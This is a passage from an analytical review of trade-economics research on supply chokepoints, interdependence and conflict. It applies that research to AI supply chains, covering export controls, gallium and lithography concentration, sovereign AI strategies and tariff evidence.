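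Their full calculation also lets buyers turn to domestic suppliers, which greatly limits the rise in costs. Suppose that half of a country's spending on the input is domestic, s is 3 among foreign suppliers, and the elasticity between domestic and foreign versions is half that, as they assume. If the country then loses 90% of its foreign supply, the input's cost is multiplied by 1.6, compared with 3.2 without domestic suppliers. Losing all foreign supply multiplies the cost by only 4. For an input that makes up 5% of a company's spending, their assumptions imply that multiplying its cost by 3.2 would reduce the company's profit by about 21%, while multiplying it by 1.6 would reduce profit by about 9%.

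Because a supplier's power rises steeply near full control, customers can reduce it a lot by moving a small share of their purchases elsewhere. If the supplier's share falls from 90% to 80%, the multiplier with s = 3 falls from 3.2 to 2.2. A new supplier that takes that 10% gains little power, since losing it would raise costs by only about 5%. Clayton and colleagues conclude that countries could gain a lot of security by diversifying a few critical inputs, without breaking up trade in general. For example, the United States and its allies often provide more than 80% or 90% of a country's foreign financial services. The researchers argue that an alternative provider with a 10% market share would be enough for a small or medium-sized economy to withstand much of the pressure.

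These calculations assume that the remaining suppliers can serve the customer at their old prices. This is reasonable when one small country loses access, but not when many customers are looking for the same replacement. The estimates of national power also use 2019 data on broad categories of goods, which can hide control over a particular mineral or machine, so they provide little direct evidence about AI.

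### Chokepoints in AI

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures concentration at each stage of the AI supply chain with data up to July 2026. Concentration is lowest among the models, which attract much of the public debate, and much higher among the machines and materials used to make chips. The last column below applies the formula to the shares he reports, with s = 3 for every stage. These values are only illustrative, since gallium is surely harder to replace than an AI model.

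| Stage | Supplier lost | Share | Cost multiplier, s = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | Largest company | 19% | 1.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Largest company | 57% | 1.5 |
| Cloud computing | Three largest companies | 63% | 1.6 |
| Cobalt refining | China | 79% | 2.2 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | 90% | 3.2 |
| Graphite processing | China | 93% | 3.8 |
| Gallium production | China | 99% | 10 |
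| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | ASML | 100% | No limit |

Advanced packaging joins the processor and its memory into a working accelerator. Graphite and cobalt matter less directly, mostly through their use in the equipment that supplies data centres with power.

A high price for one of these inputs may do little harm. Akimitsu points out that a 1% rise in an input's price raises the cost of the final product by 1% times the input's share of that cost. If gallium made up 0.1% of the cost of a chip, a tenfold rise in its price would add less than 1%. But a manufacturer that needs gallium can't make the chip without it, so the main danger is a complete loss of supply. China began requiring export licences for gallium in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024, and the price outside China rose sharply.

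China's strength in minerals comes more from refining than from its own deposits. It has 1.3% of the world's cobalt reserves but refines 79% of the world's cobalt. Gallium occurs in small amounts in the ore that refineries turn into alumina, the raw material for aluminium. Western countries refine about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium in it. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese supplies appeared. Whether or not anyone in China intended it, cheap exports removed alternative suppliers, as in the model of Clayton and colleagues.

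Gallium is also a good candidate for modest diversification. An assessment that Akimitsu cites estimates that existing bauxite and zinc processing could supply five times current production, and plants could recover the gallium without new mines. Lithography is much harder to diversify, because a second supplier would have to develop machines that only ASML has managed to sell. Under the formula, the first alternative to a monopoly brings the greatest benefit, but the formula omits the cost of building that alternative.

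AI companies can apply the same reasoning to their own suppliers. No single supplier accounts for much more than a fifth of Anthropic's planned spending on computing power. With s = 3, losing a fifth of its supply would raise its costs by about 12%, but it might struggle to replace that much at any price while capacity is scarce. Spreading its spending protects Anthropic against pressure from one cloud company, but much less against an interruption at TSMC, which manufactures chips for nearly all of its suppliers.

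A government can also hold more power over models than any company does. Akimitsu found that no company had even 20% of frontier-model use on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. But Chinese organisations had released 79 of the 164 frontier models he counted for 2025, and American ones had released 68. A customer that loses one American model can switch to another, unless the US government restricts them all.

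### States without frontier developers

On this view, every country except the United States and China is in a weak position. Woodward and Rogoyski report that these two have about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier AI, and most other countries reach the best models through foreign companies' services. The withdrawal of Anthropic's top models in June 2026 showed that an American order can end this access within days. Woodward and Rogoyski expect other states to respond to coercion by looking for alternatives, and to do so faster if it is repeated.

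People who hold this view compare AI with satellite navigation, where the possibility of losing access was enough to make even countries friendly to the United States pay for a substitute. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and afterwards it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite its alliance with the United States. Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou, and the three projects together cost tens of billions of dollars.

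Frontier AI is harder to duplicate because the frontier keeps advancing. The cost of the final training run for a leading model has grown by a factor of about 3.5 a year since 2020. Better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months, so a determined state can afford to build something like last year's model, but it would have to spend even more to keep up. The European Union plans four or five large sites with about 100,000 chips each, while SpaceX's Colossus 2 alone has about 550,000.

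Attempts at independence can also replace one form of dependence with another. Woodward and Rogoyski cite the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which found that about 70% of the national AI projects it tracked had a foreign partner, usually an American one. A country that builds data centres to escape American cloud companies typically fills them with American chips. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024. To get American chips for its planned AI campus, it accepted US export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. Customers in the models of Clayton and colleagues make similar political concessions to keep their supply.

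Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise most states not to train frontier models. A state could instead spend tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars to run existing models on computers it controls, and reserve them for government work and critical infrastructure. Adapting an open-weight model to a national language costs less than $10 million. No foreign government can switch the model off once the state has downloaded the weights.

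Such a fallback can reduce a supplier's leverage without matching the frontier, but its quality matters. In July 2026, British and American government researchers tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. A country that used an open model for its cyber defence might therefore be at a disadvantage against an attacker with access to the best closed ones. It would also depend on foreign developers to keep publishing new weights. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that China could restrict future models, and note that the United States was reportedly considering limits on access to Chinese ones.

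The main reason to expect restraint towards these countries is that American developers earn a growing part of their revenue abroad, so cutting off foreign customers would hurt the developers too. Woodward and Rogoyski accept this but point out that the US government imposed its order in June anyway. Foreign revenue gives developers a reason to keep serving these customers, but it restrains the government only as far as officials care about the developers' losses or about customers starting to look for another supplier.

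## The view that the effect depends on alternatives, balance and expectations

Proponents of the conditional view accept that cutting off a customer costs a supplier income and that threatening to do so can win concessions. They argue that whether the possible loss is large enough to hold someone back depends on each side's alternatives, the balance between their losses, and their expectations about future trade.

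Most of the evidence comes from research on trade and war. War is a far more drastic step than an export control, but in both cases a government gives up trade with a rival in the hope of gaining something else. Records of armed conflict also cover thousands of country pairs over decades, while the AI industry has produced only a handful of cases.

### How trade changes the odds of a settlement

War destroys wealth, so two governments in a dispute should both do better by settling. Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2008), in *Make Trade Not War?*, explain why they sometimes fight anyway. Each government knows more than its opponent about its own army and its citizens' endurance, and can exaggerate how well it would do in a war to get a better deal.

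In their model, the governments choose the negotiating procedure that works best on average, and either can walk out. Under this procedure, each government announces what war would be worth to it. If the announcements add up to no more than the total value of peace, S, each government gets what it announced plus half of the remainder. Otherwise they fight. When the worst possible war is worth 0, a government that actually values war at w does best to announce S/4 + 2w/3.

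Suppose S is 100 and war would be worth 40 to each government. Peace is better, but each announces 51.7, and the talks fail because the total, 103.3, exceeds S. Now suppose trade between the two countries raises S to 110, and war would end that trade, so war is still worth only 40 to each. Each announces 54.2, and they settle even though both exaggerate, because the total, 108.3, is less than S.

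Trade with other countries has the opposite effect in the model. War damages production in both countries, and a country that buys many goods elsewhere loses less of what it consumes. For two countries of equal size, the relative cost of war, C, and the chance that a dispute leads to war are roughly:

C = sλ/(s − 1) + τ·x − (λ/(s − 1) − μ)·y

chance of war = 1 − (C/V)²

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
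|---|---|---|
| s | Elasticity of substitution between different products | 4 |
| λ | Share of productive capacity that war destroys | 0.12 |
| τ | Rise in the cost of trading with the opponent | 0.4 |
| μ | Rise in the cost of trading with everyone else | 0 |
| x | Imports from the opponent as a share of income | 0.05 |
| y | Imports from everyone else as a share of income | 0.25 |
| V | How much the governments don't know about each other | 0.2 |

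With these invented values, C is 0.17 and the chance of war is 28%. If imports from the opponent double, the chance falls to 10%. If imports from everyone else double instead, it rises to 36%.

The second effect reverses if war disrupts trade with other countries badly enough (μ greater than λ/(s − 1)). Martin and colleagues warn that it may also reverse for the parts and materials that go into other products, because these often have to be used together. This matters a great deal for AI because only alternative sources of the same input help. A chip manufacturer that loses its lithography machines gains nothing from having several suppliers of memory.

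### What the conflict records show

Martin and colleagues tested the model on armed confrontations between 1950 and 2000, from mobilisations and blockades to wars with at least 1,000 military deaths. Of 536,381 yearly observations of country pairs, 2,390 (0.45%) involved such a conflict. Trade between the opponents fell more than a third below its normal level and took about 17 years to recover. Their trade with other countries hardly changed, as the model requires.

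Showing that trade affects conflict is harder, because countries may trade little when they expect to fight, and friendly countries may trade more and fight less for some other reason. Martin and colleagues therefore compared conflict with trade four years earlier and accounted for past conflicts, alliances and political systems. They also followed the same pairs of countries over time, so that permanent differences between pairs could not explain the results. They then used two instruments, meaning outside influences on trade that should not directly affect whether a pair fights. These were the tariff preferences that Europe gave poor countries and a pair's distance from other large economies, which changes as those economies grow.

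The effect of openness to other countries held up in almost all these tests. The effect of trade between the two countries was weaker. It was barely significant in the preferred estimate, disappeared when the researchers followed the same pairs of countries over time, and returned when they used the instruments. They attribute the weaker results to poor trade data on countries in conflict.

For countries less than 1,000 km apart, they estimated what the risk in 2000 would have been if trade had stayed at its 1970 level:

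| Trade levels | Chance of conflict in 2000 |
|---|---|
| Actual levels | 4.46% |
| 1970 level between the two countries | 4.81% |
| 1970 level with everyone else | 3.41% |
| 1970 level for both | 3.67% |

The growth of trade thus raised the risk of conflict between near neighbours by about a fifth. The effects were extremely small for countries more than 2,000 km apart, and the United States and China are much further apart than that. Martin and colleagues attribute the difference to neighbours having more disputes that could escalate, such as those over borders or minorities. The United States and China have many disputes for countries so far apart, so distance may be a poor guide in their case.

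Pyun and Lee dispute the finding about trade with third countries. In *Globalisation promotes peace* (2009), they used data from the same half-century and found that 10% more openness to the world lowers the chance of conflict between two countries by about 2.6%. They suggest that other trading partners prefer to deal with peaceful countries, so an aggressor puts all its trade at risk. In a later brief for the Cato Institute, they add that trade between the two countries matters more for neighbours, while openness to the world matters more for distant pairs.

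Ito (2025), in *Trade and War, Revisited*, repeated the 2008 analysis with data for 1976–2014. He found both effects when he compared conflict with trade in the same year, but neither when he used trade from four years earlier. The same-year comparison is the most likely to confuse cause and effect. He also found errors in the data on European tariff preferences. The number of countries in a pair that received them should be 0, 1 or 2, but the data included values such as 5 and 8. After he corrected these errors, the instruments no longer gave useful results.

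The evidence that trade between two countries reduces conflict between them has become stronger. *The “Peace Dividend” of International Trade* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the effect using the spread of air freight, which helped some pairs of countries much more than others. Goods from Lithuania to Iraq travel 14,000 km by sea but less than 3,000 km by air, while Germany and Norway already had a short sea route. CSIS's *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*, which one of the researchers co-wrote, reports that when air freight doubled trade between two countries, the chance of conflict fell by roughly 30%. An analysis of the opening of Soviet airspace in 1985 gave similar results.

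This average effect is not enough to support the conditional view, which predicts that the same amount of trade restrains a country less if it has other partners. Yakovlev and Spleen (2022), whose argument Ito summarises, point out that total trade with other countries is a poor measure of alternatives, because a country can trade a lot and still rely on one partner. They therefore multiply a country's trade with its rival by the Herfindahl–Hirschman index of its trading partners, which measures how concentrated its trade is. Ito found that a higher value of this product goes with fewer disputes, though the association is weaker for authoritarian states.

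Ito also examined supply chains by measuring how much two countries use each other's inputs in their exports. Closer links go with fewer disputes between democracies, and his estimates imply that this effect is about 60% as large between a democracy and an authoritarian state, compared with only about a quarter as large for ordinary trade. This is mildly encouraging for the United States and China, but Ito measured trade and disputes in the same year, so part of the link may arise because good relations lead to shared production.

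Alternatives can also appear faster than governments expect. *Come Sail Your Ships Around Me* (2026) found that after one of the largest disruptions to shipping in decades, trade between the affected countries recovered within months as shipping companies adapted. If governments expect such recoveries, the prospect of lost trade will deter them less. But a ship can change routes much more easily than a chip manufacturer can replace ASML as a supplier.

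### Balance between the two sides

In *Power and Interdependence* (1977), the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye distinguished between sensitivity, which is how much a disruption hurts a country at first, and vulnerability, which is how much it still hurts after the country has adjusted. A country with good alternatives may be sensitive without being very vulnerable. Keohane and Nye argued that when dependence is uneven, the less dependent side gains power, and they repeated this argument in a 2025 essay, *The End of the Long American Century*. They also argue that a country that sells more to its partner than it buys looks successful, but the partner can put pressure on it by restricting imports.

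The paradox applies to goods that customers can easily buy elsewhere, but not to AI chips while they are scarce, because Nvidia has other buyers waiting.

Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig (2025), in *The Fragmentation Paradox*, show how balance matters in an updated version of the 2008 model. If war would cost the two countries Cₙ and Cₘ, then:

chance of a peaceful settlement = ((Cₙ + Cₘ)/η)², up to a maximum of 1

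average concession by country n = (Cₙ − Cₘ)/2

η measures how much the two governments don't know about each other. The chance of peace depends on the sum of the two countries' losses from war, and the concessions depend on the difference between those losses. Suppose your country would lose 10 from a war, your rival would lose 6, and η is 16. The dispute always ends peacefully, but you concede 2 on average. If you reduce your dependence so that you would lose 8, your average concession falls to 1, but the chance of peace falls to 77%. A country can therefore have a good reason to reduce its dependence even though this makes conflict more likely.

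Mayer and colleagues applied the model to the United States and China. In the mid-1990s, China's greater dependence led it to make concessions worth about 0.2% of US consumption. By 2015, American dependence on China had grown so much that these concessions had almost disappeared. A 25% rise in the cost of selling Chinese goods to the United States would make both countries less dependent and lower the chance of a peaceful settlement by about 3 percentage points. The best US tariff in the model is 8%, compared with 13% if the government ignores the risk of war.

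These results assume that any dispute in 2018 would certainly have ended peacefully. If the starting point is much more dangerous, the case for reducing dependence is stronger, and the best tariff returns to 13% when the initial chance of peace is below 60%. War would reduce each country's consumption by about 14%, but lost trade accounts for only about 1.3 percentage points of the American loss. Most of the restraint in the model therefore comes from fear of destruction. Export controls don't destroy factories, so nearly all the restraint on using them has to come from the value of the trade itself.

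### Expected trade

A government deciding whether to break with a rival has to consider future trade as well as present trade. Dale Copeland, another political scientist, based his theory of trade expectations on this point in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015). A dependent state that expects trade to continue has a lot to lose from conflict. If it expects its rival to cut it off, it has much less to lose and may prefer to fight before it becomes weaker.

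Japan in 1941 is the best-known example. It got most of its oil from the United States, which stopped the supply that summer, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December. Germany before 1914 is a harder case because it traded heavily with its future enemies. Copeland argues that German leaders chose war because they expected other powers to restrict their access to markets and raw materials. Such explanations are hard to verify because historians have to infer expectations from what leaders said and wrote. A leader who wanted war for other reasons could also have claimed that the country was about to be cut off from trade.

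Aizenman, Desbordes and Saadaoui (2026), in *Bilateral Conflict Risk and Trade*, found that military and trade-related hostility both reduce trade substantially, while ordinary diplomatic quarrels have no effect. Retaliation adds to the losses over several months. They estimate that worsening relations over the past decade have put about $334 billion of trade at risk, half of it between the United States and China. This is some indirect evidence that companies ignore routine quarrels but take trade threats seriously. The trade they then give up leaves both governments with less to lose.

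### When holding back pays

A simple inequality combines the three conditions. Let v be what a relationship is worth to one side each year, r the rate at which that side discounts future income, and q the yearly chance that the relationship ends whatever it does. If the side holds back, it receives v at the end of this year, v the year after with probability 1 − q, and so on. The total value today is:

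v/(1 + r) + v(1 − q)/(1 + r)² + v(1 − q)²/(1 + r)³ + … = v/(r + q)

Suppose a self-protective measure would end the relationship but bring a one-off gain G. The side holds back if:

G < v/(r + q)

With v = 10 and r = 0.1, a relationship that will never end by itself is worth 100. If it has a 30% chance of ending each year (q), it is worth only 25. A gain of 40 would therefore justify a break only in the second case, even though present trade is the same in both. The relationship is worth 40 when q is 15%, so the gain justifies a break if q is higher than that.

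Alternatives affect v, which is only the extra value of this partner over the next best one. Balance matters because each side has its own v, and the exchange is safe only if both sides satisfy the inequality. If one side would lose 10 a year without the relationship and the other would lose 1, the second side will break it for a gain of just over 10, even when q is zero.

The inequality describes the decision to carry out a measure. A supplier loses none of v if its threat succeeds, and loses less from a partial measure than from a complete break. A government that bans only the most advanced chips may lose a fifth of v and still get most of G. Restraint may therefore prevent complete breaks but do little to stop threats and limited controls.

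### A large prize and announced self-reliance

A developer that gets far enough ahead in AI might win a prize much larger than its ordinary profits, for example if AI systems take over the work of improving AI. Suppose the prize is worth 1,000 and cutting off a rival raises the developer's chance of winning it by 10 percentage points. This adds 100 to the gain, raising G from 40 to 140, so even a relationship worth 100 no longer prevents a break.

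But the rival may retaliate. If it controls an input the first developer needs, the break might lower the first developer's chance of winning by 2 points overall. The prize then reduces G by 20, to 20, and the first developer holds back even when q is 30%. A large prize therefore makes one-sided dependence more dangerous, but it can strengthen restraint when each side could seriously slow the other.

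Expecting AI to change everything soon also shortens the period over which a developer values its commercial relationships. If a developer thinks today's relationships will be worthless after three years, their value with v = 10 and r = 0.1 is about 25, the same as with a 30% yearly chance of a break.

Announcing a plan for self-reliance affects q, the supplier's estimate of the yearly chance of losing the customer. Suppose q is 5%, which makes the relationship worth about 67 to the supplier. The customer then announces a programme to make the product itself, to protect against being cut off, and q rises to 25%. The relationship is now worth about 29, so the supplier would cut the customer off at once for a gain of 40, which would not have been enough before.

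The danger of a cut-off should be greatest between the customer's announcement that it will develop substitutes and the first usable ones. Once the customer can manage without the supplier, a cut-off does it little harm, so the supplier has less to gain from one. A customer may therefore prefer to develop its substitutes quietly, or promise to keep buying for a fixed period.

### What the conditional view predicts

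The inequality gives six conditions under which restraint is likely to fail, and each leads to a prediction about AI supply chains.

| Condition | Why restraint fails | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| One side can easily replace the other | Its v is small | Suppliers with many waiting customers cut off rivals more readily |
| Dependence is lopsided | One side loses little | The less dependent side acts first, and the other makes concessions or builds substitutes |
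| The sides expect a break | q is high | Controls follow credible plans for self-reliance and come before the substitutes are ready |
| A break promises a decisive lead | G is large | Restraint is weakest for the inputs that most affect who leads, unless the rival can retaliate in kind |
| The decision-maker doesn't bear the loss | It ignores much of v | Governments stop sales that companies would have continued |
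| A limited measure brings most of the gain | It puts little of v at risk | Partial controls are more common than complete breaks |

If interdependence discourages self-protection, developers and suppliers that trade a lot with each other should take fewer measures to protect themselves. Such measures should be more common wherever one side is exposed if dependence instead invites coercion. The conditional view improves on both only if relationships with similar amounts of trade turn out differently depending on what alternatives each side has, how evenly they depend on each other, or how long they expect the relationship to last.

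A fair test of the inequality has to estimate G and the parties' expectations of a break from what people knew before the measure, such as contract lengths, published plans for new factories, or the number of other buyers waiting for the same chips. Otherwise, an analyst could easily make the inequality fit any outcome by deciding afterwards that G must have been large or that the parties must have expected a break.

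## Do integrated supply chains reduce protectionism?

Tariffs provide the best evidence on whether shared production restrains governments, because there are thousands of them and economists can estimate how much of one country's work goes into another country's goods. Governments tend to set somewhat lower tariffs on imports that contain more of their own country's work. The effect is strongest when suppliers make specialised parts and when companies import from their own foreign factories. But this is an average effect measured in ordinary times, and shared production did not stop the United States from raising tariffs sharply in 2018 and again in 2025.

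### Lower tariffs on goods with home content

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) generally have to charge one another the same tariff on a given product, but they can charge some partners less, such as poor countries or members of the same trade agreement. Blanchard and colleagues used these discounts to test their theory that shared production lowers tariffs. They collected tariffs on finished goods in 14 industries for 14 economies, counting the European Union as one, in five years between 1995 and 2015. They then estimated each product's home content, which is how much of its value was added in the importing country.

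The main comparison is between trading partners of the same importer, in the same industry and year, so a country's general attitude to free trade can't explain the results. Tariffs were about 5 percentage points lower on the partners whose goods had the most home content than on those whose goods had the least, a big difference when the median tariff is about 8%. But the first group had about 150 times as much home content, relative to imports, as the second. The same estimate implies that doubling this ratio goes with a tariff only about 0.7 percentage points lower.

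Trade agreements account for much of the difference. When Blanchard and colleagues compare only countries with the same trade-agreement status, the gap shrinks to a little over 2 points. This smaller figure is too low if countries sign agreements partly because they already produce things together, and the larger one is too high if they sign them for other reasons, such as being neighbours. Low tariffs may also lead to integrated supply chains, since they encourage companies to send parts to the partner country and assemble goods there.

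Foreign content in a country's own products also affects tariffs. Over the period, average tariffs fell by about 2 points more in industries where this content grew relative to imports than in industries where it shrank, as the theory predicts.

### Antidumping duties that come up for review

Companies sometimes accuse foreign competitors of dumping, or selling a product abroad for less than it costs to make or less than its price at home. If the government agrees and finds that domestic producers have suffered, it can impose an antidumping duty, a tariff on that product from that country. These duties are the most common temporary trade barriers that WTO rules allow.

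Blanchard and colleagues found that these barriers cover a smaller share of imports from partners whose goods contain more content from the importing country. The link is more than four times as strong for Chinese goods as for others. China is also the main target, accounting for about 30% of the combinations of importer, exporter and industry in which such a barrier applied.

A 1995 change in WTO rules allows a better test of cause and effect. Since then, an antidumping duty has had to end after five years unless the government reviews it and finds that dumping and the harm from it would probably continue or return. Companies and officials therefore can't pick a convenient time for the decision. *Global value chains and the removal of trade protection* (Bown, Erbahar and Zanardi, 2021) treats these deadlines as something close to an experiment. In 2000, for example, the United States dropped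 its duty on Dutch brass sheet and strip but kept its duty on the Japanese product. In the preceding years, the American content of Dutch metal production had grown by 3%, while that of Japanese metal production had fallen by 64%.

Their data cover ten importers, 41 trading partners and 18 industries. The main analysis uses 1,184 decisions from 2000 to 2013, in which governments removed 37% of the duties, but only 25% of those on Chinese goods. For each decision, the researchers measured how much the home content of the exporter's industry had grown over four years, giving more weight to products that companies often trade with their own subsidiaries. A duty may itself discourage companies from supplying the exporter, which would distort the comparison, so they used only the growth they could predict from the exporter's sales to other countries.

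For the four high-income importers (Australia, Canada, the European Union and the United States), one standard deviation higher growth raised the chance of removal by 9.3 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 36%. The study found no effect for the six emerging economies, which include China and India, and suggests that these countries had less shared production and less experience with antidumping reviews. But the estimate for this group is so imprecise that the true effect could be as large as in the richer countries.

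The result for high-income countries holds in most of the checks. It loses statistical significance when the sample includes only duties that date from before 2002, or only those that governments formally reviewed. In both cases it becomes significant again when the researchers allow for a steady trend instead of treating each year separately. They also had to use American figures on trade within companies for every importer. But an analysis of 118 American duties that came up for review in 2000 and 2001, most of them because of the new rule, gave an even larger effect of 15 percentage points.

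Bown and colleagues also examined duties on inputs, which Blanchard and colleagues did not, and for which the latter's theory makes no general prediction. The effect on these duties was positive but only about a third as large as for finished goods. This is a little encouraging for AI, where most disputes concern inputs, although only 98 of the decisions in this comparison involved finished goods.

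Antidumping duties affect a very small part of trade. Bown and colleagues calculate that, by 2007, the growth of home content had freed about 15% of the imports under these duties in high-income countries, or only 0.15% of those countries' total imports.

### Specialised parts

A tariff on the finished product hurts suppliers less if they can easily switch from foreign to domestic customers. In the model in *The political economy of protection in GVCs* (Ludema, Mayda and colleagues, 2021), domestic parts in imported goods lower the optimal tariff when suppliers customise the parts for each market, but can raise it when the parts are interchangeable.

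They tested this on the trade policies of 23 countries towards China from 2002 to 2007. They used Chinese customs records of each company's imports and exports to identify factories that import parts duty-free and turn them into finished products for export. The iPhone is a typical product of such factories. For each product, they divided the value of the parts a country sold to these factories by the value of the finished goods it bought from China. This ratio averaged about 5%.

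A simple comparison shows almost no link between this ratio and tariffs. But a high tariff reduces imports, which automatically raises the ratio and can hide a restraining effect. Ludema and colleagues therefore used only the differences in the ratio that transport costs could predict. On this estimate, a ratio one standard deviation higher (about 14 percentage points) lowers the tariff by 2.4 percentage points, compared with an average tariff of 6.3%.

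In the study, higher home content also lowers the chance of an antidumping case by 4.7 percentage points. The average chance was only 1.1%, so a drop that large is impossible for a typical product. The simple and adjusted comparisons also give very different results. The study is therefore better evidence that home content restrains protection than of the size of the effect.

The restraint appears mainly for products with customised parts. Most tests showed no significant effect for products with other parts. Similarly, Blanchard and colleagues found that home content from manufacturing, which often consists of specialised parts, goes with lower tariffs, while home content from sectors such as raw materials and services does not.

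Nvidia's chips are very advanced but not customised in this sense, because any AI developer can use them. Broadcom's work on Google's TPUs is closer to the customised parts in the study, because Broadcom can't simply sell the same design to someone else.

### Companies with factories abroad

In *Global Supply Chains, Currency Undervaluation, and Firm Protectionist Demands*, Jensen, Quinn and Weymouth (2013) compared American companies that asked for antidumping duties with others in the same industries. They found census records for 425 of the organisations that filed petitions between 1993 and 2009. This working paper was the basis for their 2015 article on companies with production abroad.

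The companies that filed these complaints were mostly large and did a lot of business abroad. On average, they ranked in the 88th percentile of their industry by number of employees, and 68% of them imported goods. But only 12% imported the kind of product they were complaining about from their own affiliates in the country they filed against, so a duty would usually not hurt their own foreign business.

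American petitions became less common in the 2000s, even though imports were growing. Jensen and colleagues suggest that growing production in China made the 25% threshold for petitions harder to reach. The table shows the share of workers in industries with petitions between 1993 and 1997 who were employed by companies that imported from China.

| Companies that imported from China | Share of employment, 1993 | Share of employment, 2009 |
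|---|---|---|
| From any supplier | 41% | 60% |
| From their own affiliates | 22% | 41% |

The increase is large, but the explanation is only partly convincing. Even in 2009, companies that didn't import from Chinese affiliates employed 59% of the workers, more than enough to reach the threshold if they could agree to file.

Jensen and colleagues also counted the petitions against each country in each year from 1997 to 2011. When a country's currency was undervalued, making its goods unusually cheap, imports from companies' own affiliates there were associated with fewer petitions, while imports from unrelated companies were associated with more. A cheap foreign currency hurts American companies that compete with the imports but lowers costs for those that manufacture in the country, so companies in the same industry can have opposing interests.

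When the researchers left the currency out of the analysis, countries that sent more goods to related American companies faced more petitions. The study therefore doesn't support the general claim that trade within companies reduces demands for protection. In an analysis of China alone, higher imports from affiliates were associated with fewer petitions and higher imports from unrelated companies with more, but this analysis had at most about 15 yearly observations.

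Newer company-level data give the claim more support. *Firm Connectivity and Trade Protection under Global Value Chains*, a dissertation at the University of Maryland, covers all the domestic companies involved in American antidumping cases from 2010 to 2020 and matches them with millions of shipping records. Companies with more foreign affiliates took part less often. Many companies stayed silent or opposed duties that would have protected their whole industry, and petitions were more likely to fail when more companies objected.

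Ownership can also affect tariff discounts. Blanchard and Matschke (2015), as summarised by Ludema and colleagues, found that when American companies' foreign affiliates export 10% more to the United States, their host country becomes 4 percentage points more likely to get duty-free access.

Most of the important links in the AI supply chain are between separate companies. Nvidia doesn't own TSMC's factories, and Anthropic rents most of its computing power. Amazon's minority investment in Anthropic is a partial exception, but the evidence from trade comes mainly from companies that run their own production abroad, and those companies have much more at stake.

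### Domestic suppliers as allies

Domestic supply chains can make protection easier to get. In 2020, American mattress makers asked for antidumping duties, and several members of Congress wrote a letter in support, arguing that the duties would also help the companies that supply mattress makers with textiles, foam and springs. Betz and Hummel (2025) argue in *Supplying Influence* that a company with many domestic suppliers has an advantage because politicians can present help for the company as help for many industries and districts. The main carmakers in Tennessee, for instance, employ about 12,000 people in five counties, but their suppliers employ another 82,000 and have sites in 80 of the state's 95 counties.

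For each industry, Betz and Hummel measured these ties by adding up the shares of its suppliers' output that it buys. If, hypothetically, mattress makers bought 40% of all foam, 20% of all springs and 10% of all textiles, the total would be 0.7. Betz and Hummel calculated this for American industries from more than 600,000 customer–supplier relationships and compared the results with the outcomes of 918 antidumping petitions from 1992 to 2019.

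The predicted chance of success is 62% for a product at the 25th percentile of the measure and 82% for one at the 75th percentile. Petitions with stronger supplier ties also attracted written support from more members of Congress.

The data link industries, not individual companies, so they don't show whether a particular mattress maker buys American foam. Companies also decide when to petition, and those with many suppliers might choose stronger cases. Betz and Hummel partly address this by comparing petitions from the same company for different products, which were still more likely to succeed when the product had stronger supplier ties. They also tried to isolate the effect of these ties using exchange rates, which influence how much companies buy from domestic suppliers. One version of that analysis supports their argument, but the other is also consistent with no effect.

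The argument also doesn't explain protection against China very well. Supplier ties had a smaller and statistically insignificant effect in cases against countries that the United States treats as non-market economies, including China and Vietnam. American officials have more freedom to decide what counts as a fair price in these cases, so a petitioner may need less political help.

Researchers disagree about how much political help matters in general. The Maryland dissertation describes the US International Trade Commission, which decides whether imports have harmed an industry, as largely independent and similar to a court. Betz and Hummel point out that the president nominates its members and Congress controls its budget. By law, the Commission must consider harm to the industry that makes the product, not to its suppliers. Companies and members of Congress regularly talk about suppliers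 anyway, which would be a waste of time if the Commission followed only the law.

Suppliers don't always side with their domestic customers, because those that also sell abroad have reasons to support their foreign customers too. Ludema and colleagues found that countries protect a product more when the suppliers of its parts have a trade association, but that this effect weakens as the suppliers sell more to Chinese factories.

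Betz and Hummel also found that industries that replaced domestic suppliers with foreign ones were less successful with their petitions. Global supply chains may therefore reduce protection by leaving companies with fewer allies at home, but the same companies might also have fewer allies when they want to stop a tariff. A chip designer that manufactures in Taiwan, for example, can't tell many members of Congress that its factories buy from their districts.

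### How one barrier leads to another

Suppose a pipe costs $100 to make, including $60 for steel. If a tariff raises the domestic price of steel by 25%, the pipe costs $115 to make, while foreign pipe makers still pay the old price for steel. Domestic pipe makers then have a reason to ask for a tariff of about 15% on pipes, and companies that use pipes may want protection too.

Economists call this cascading protection. Bown and colleagues trace the idea to a model by Hoekman and Leidy (1992) and note that Erbahar and Zi (2017) found evidence of it in American trade barriers by following the links between industries. In a later case that fits the pattern, the United States taxed imported steel and aluminium in 2018 and extended those tariffs in January 2020 to products made from the metals, such as nails and car bumpers.

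Trade barriers on inputs hurt companies further down the chain. Bown and colleagues cite research showing that American barriers destroyed jobs in the industries that use the inputs, and that Indian companies facing antidumping duties on important inputs cut production severely. The more industries rely on a foreign input, the more companies a tariff on it can hurt. Some of these companies will oppose the tariff, but others will ask for tariffs to protect their own products.

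Export restrictions can also lead to higher tariffs. Starting from 2005 trade, Blanchard and colleagues simulated what would happen if the G7, which they defined as Australia, Canada, the European Union, Japan and the United States, stopped supplying inputs to China. The optimal tariffs of all five on finished Chinese goods rose, while other countries' tariffs barely changed.

The size of the tariff increase depends on each economy's imports of Chinese goods as well as its home content in them. Without the inputs, Chinese goods cost more to make, so all five economies buy fewer of them. American imports of these goods fall by about as much as their American content. Japan's content falls by more than its imports, which gives it a reason to raise its tariff further.

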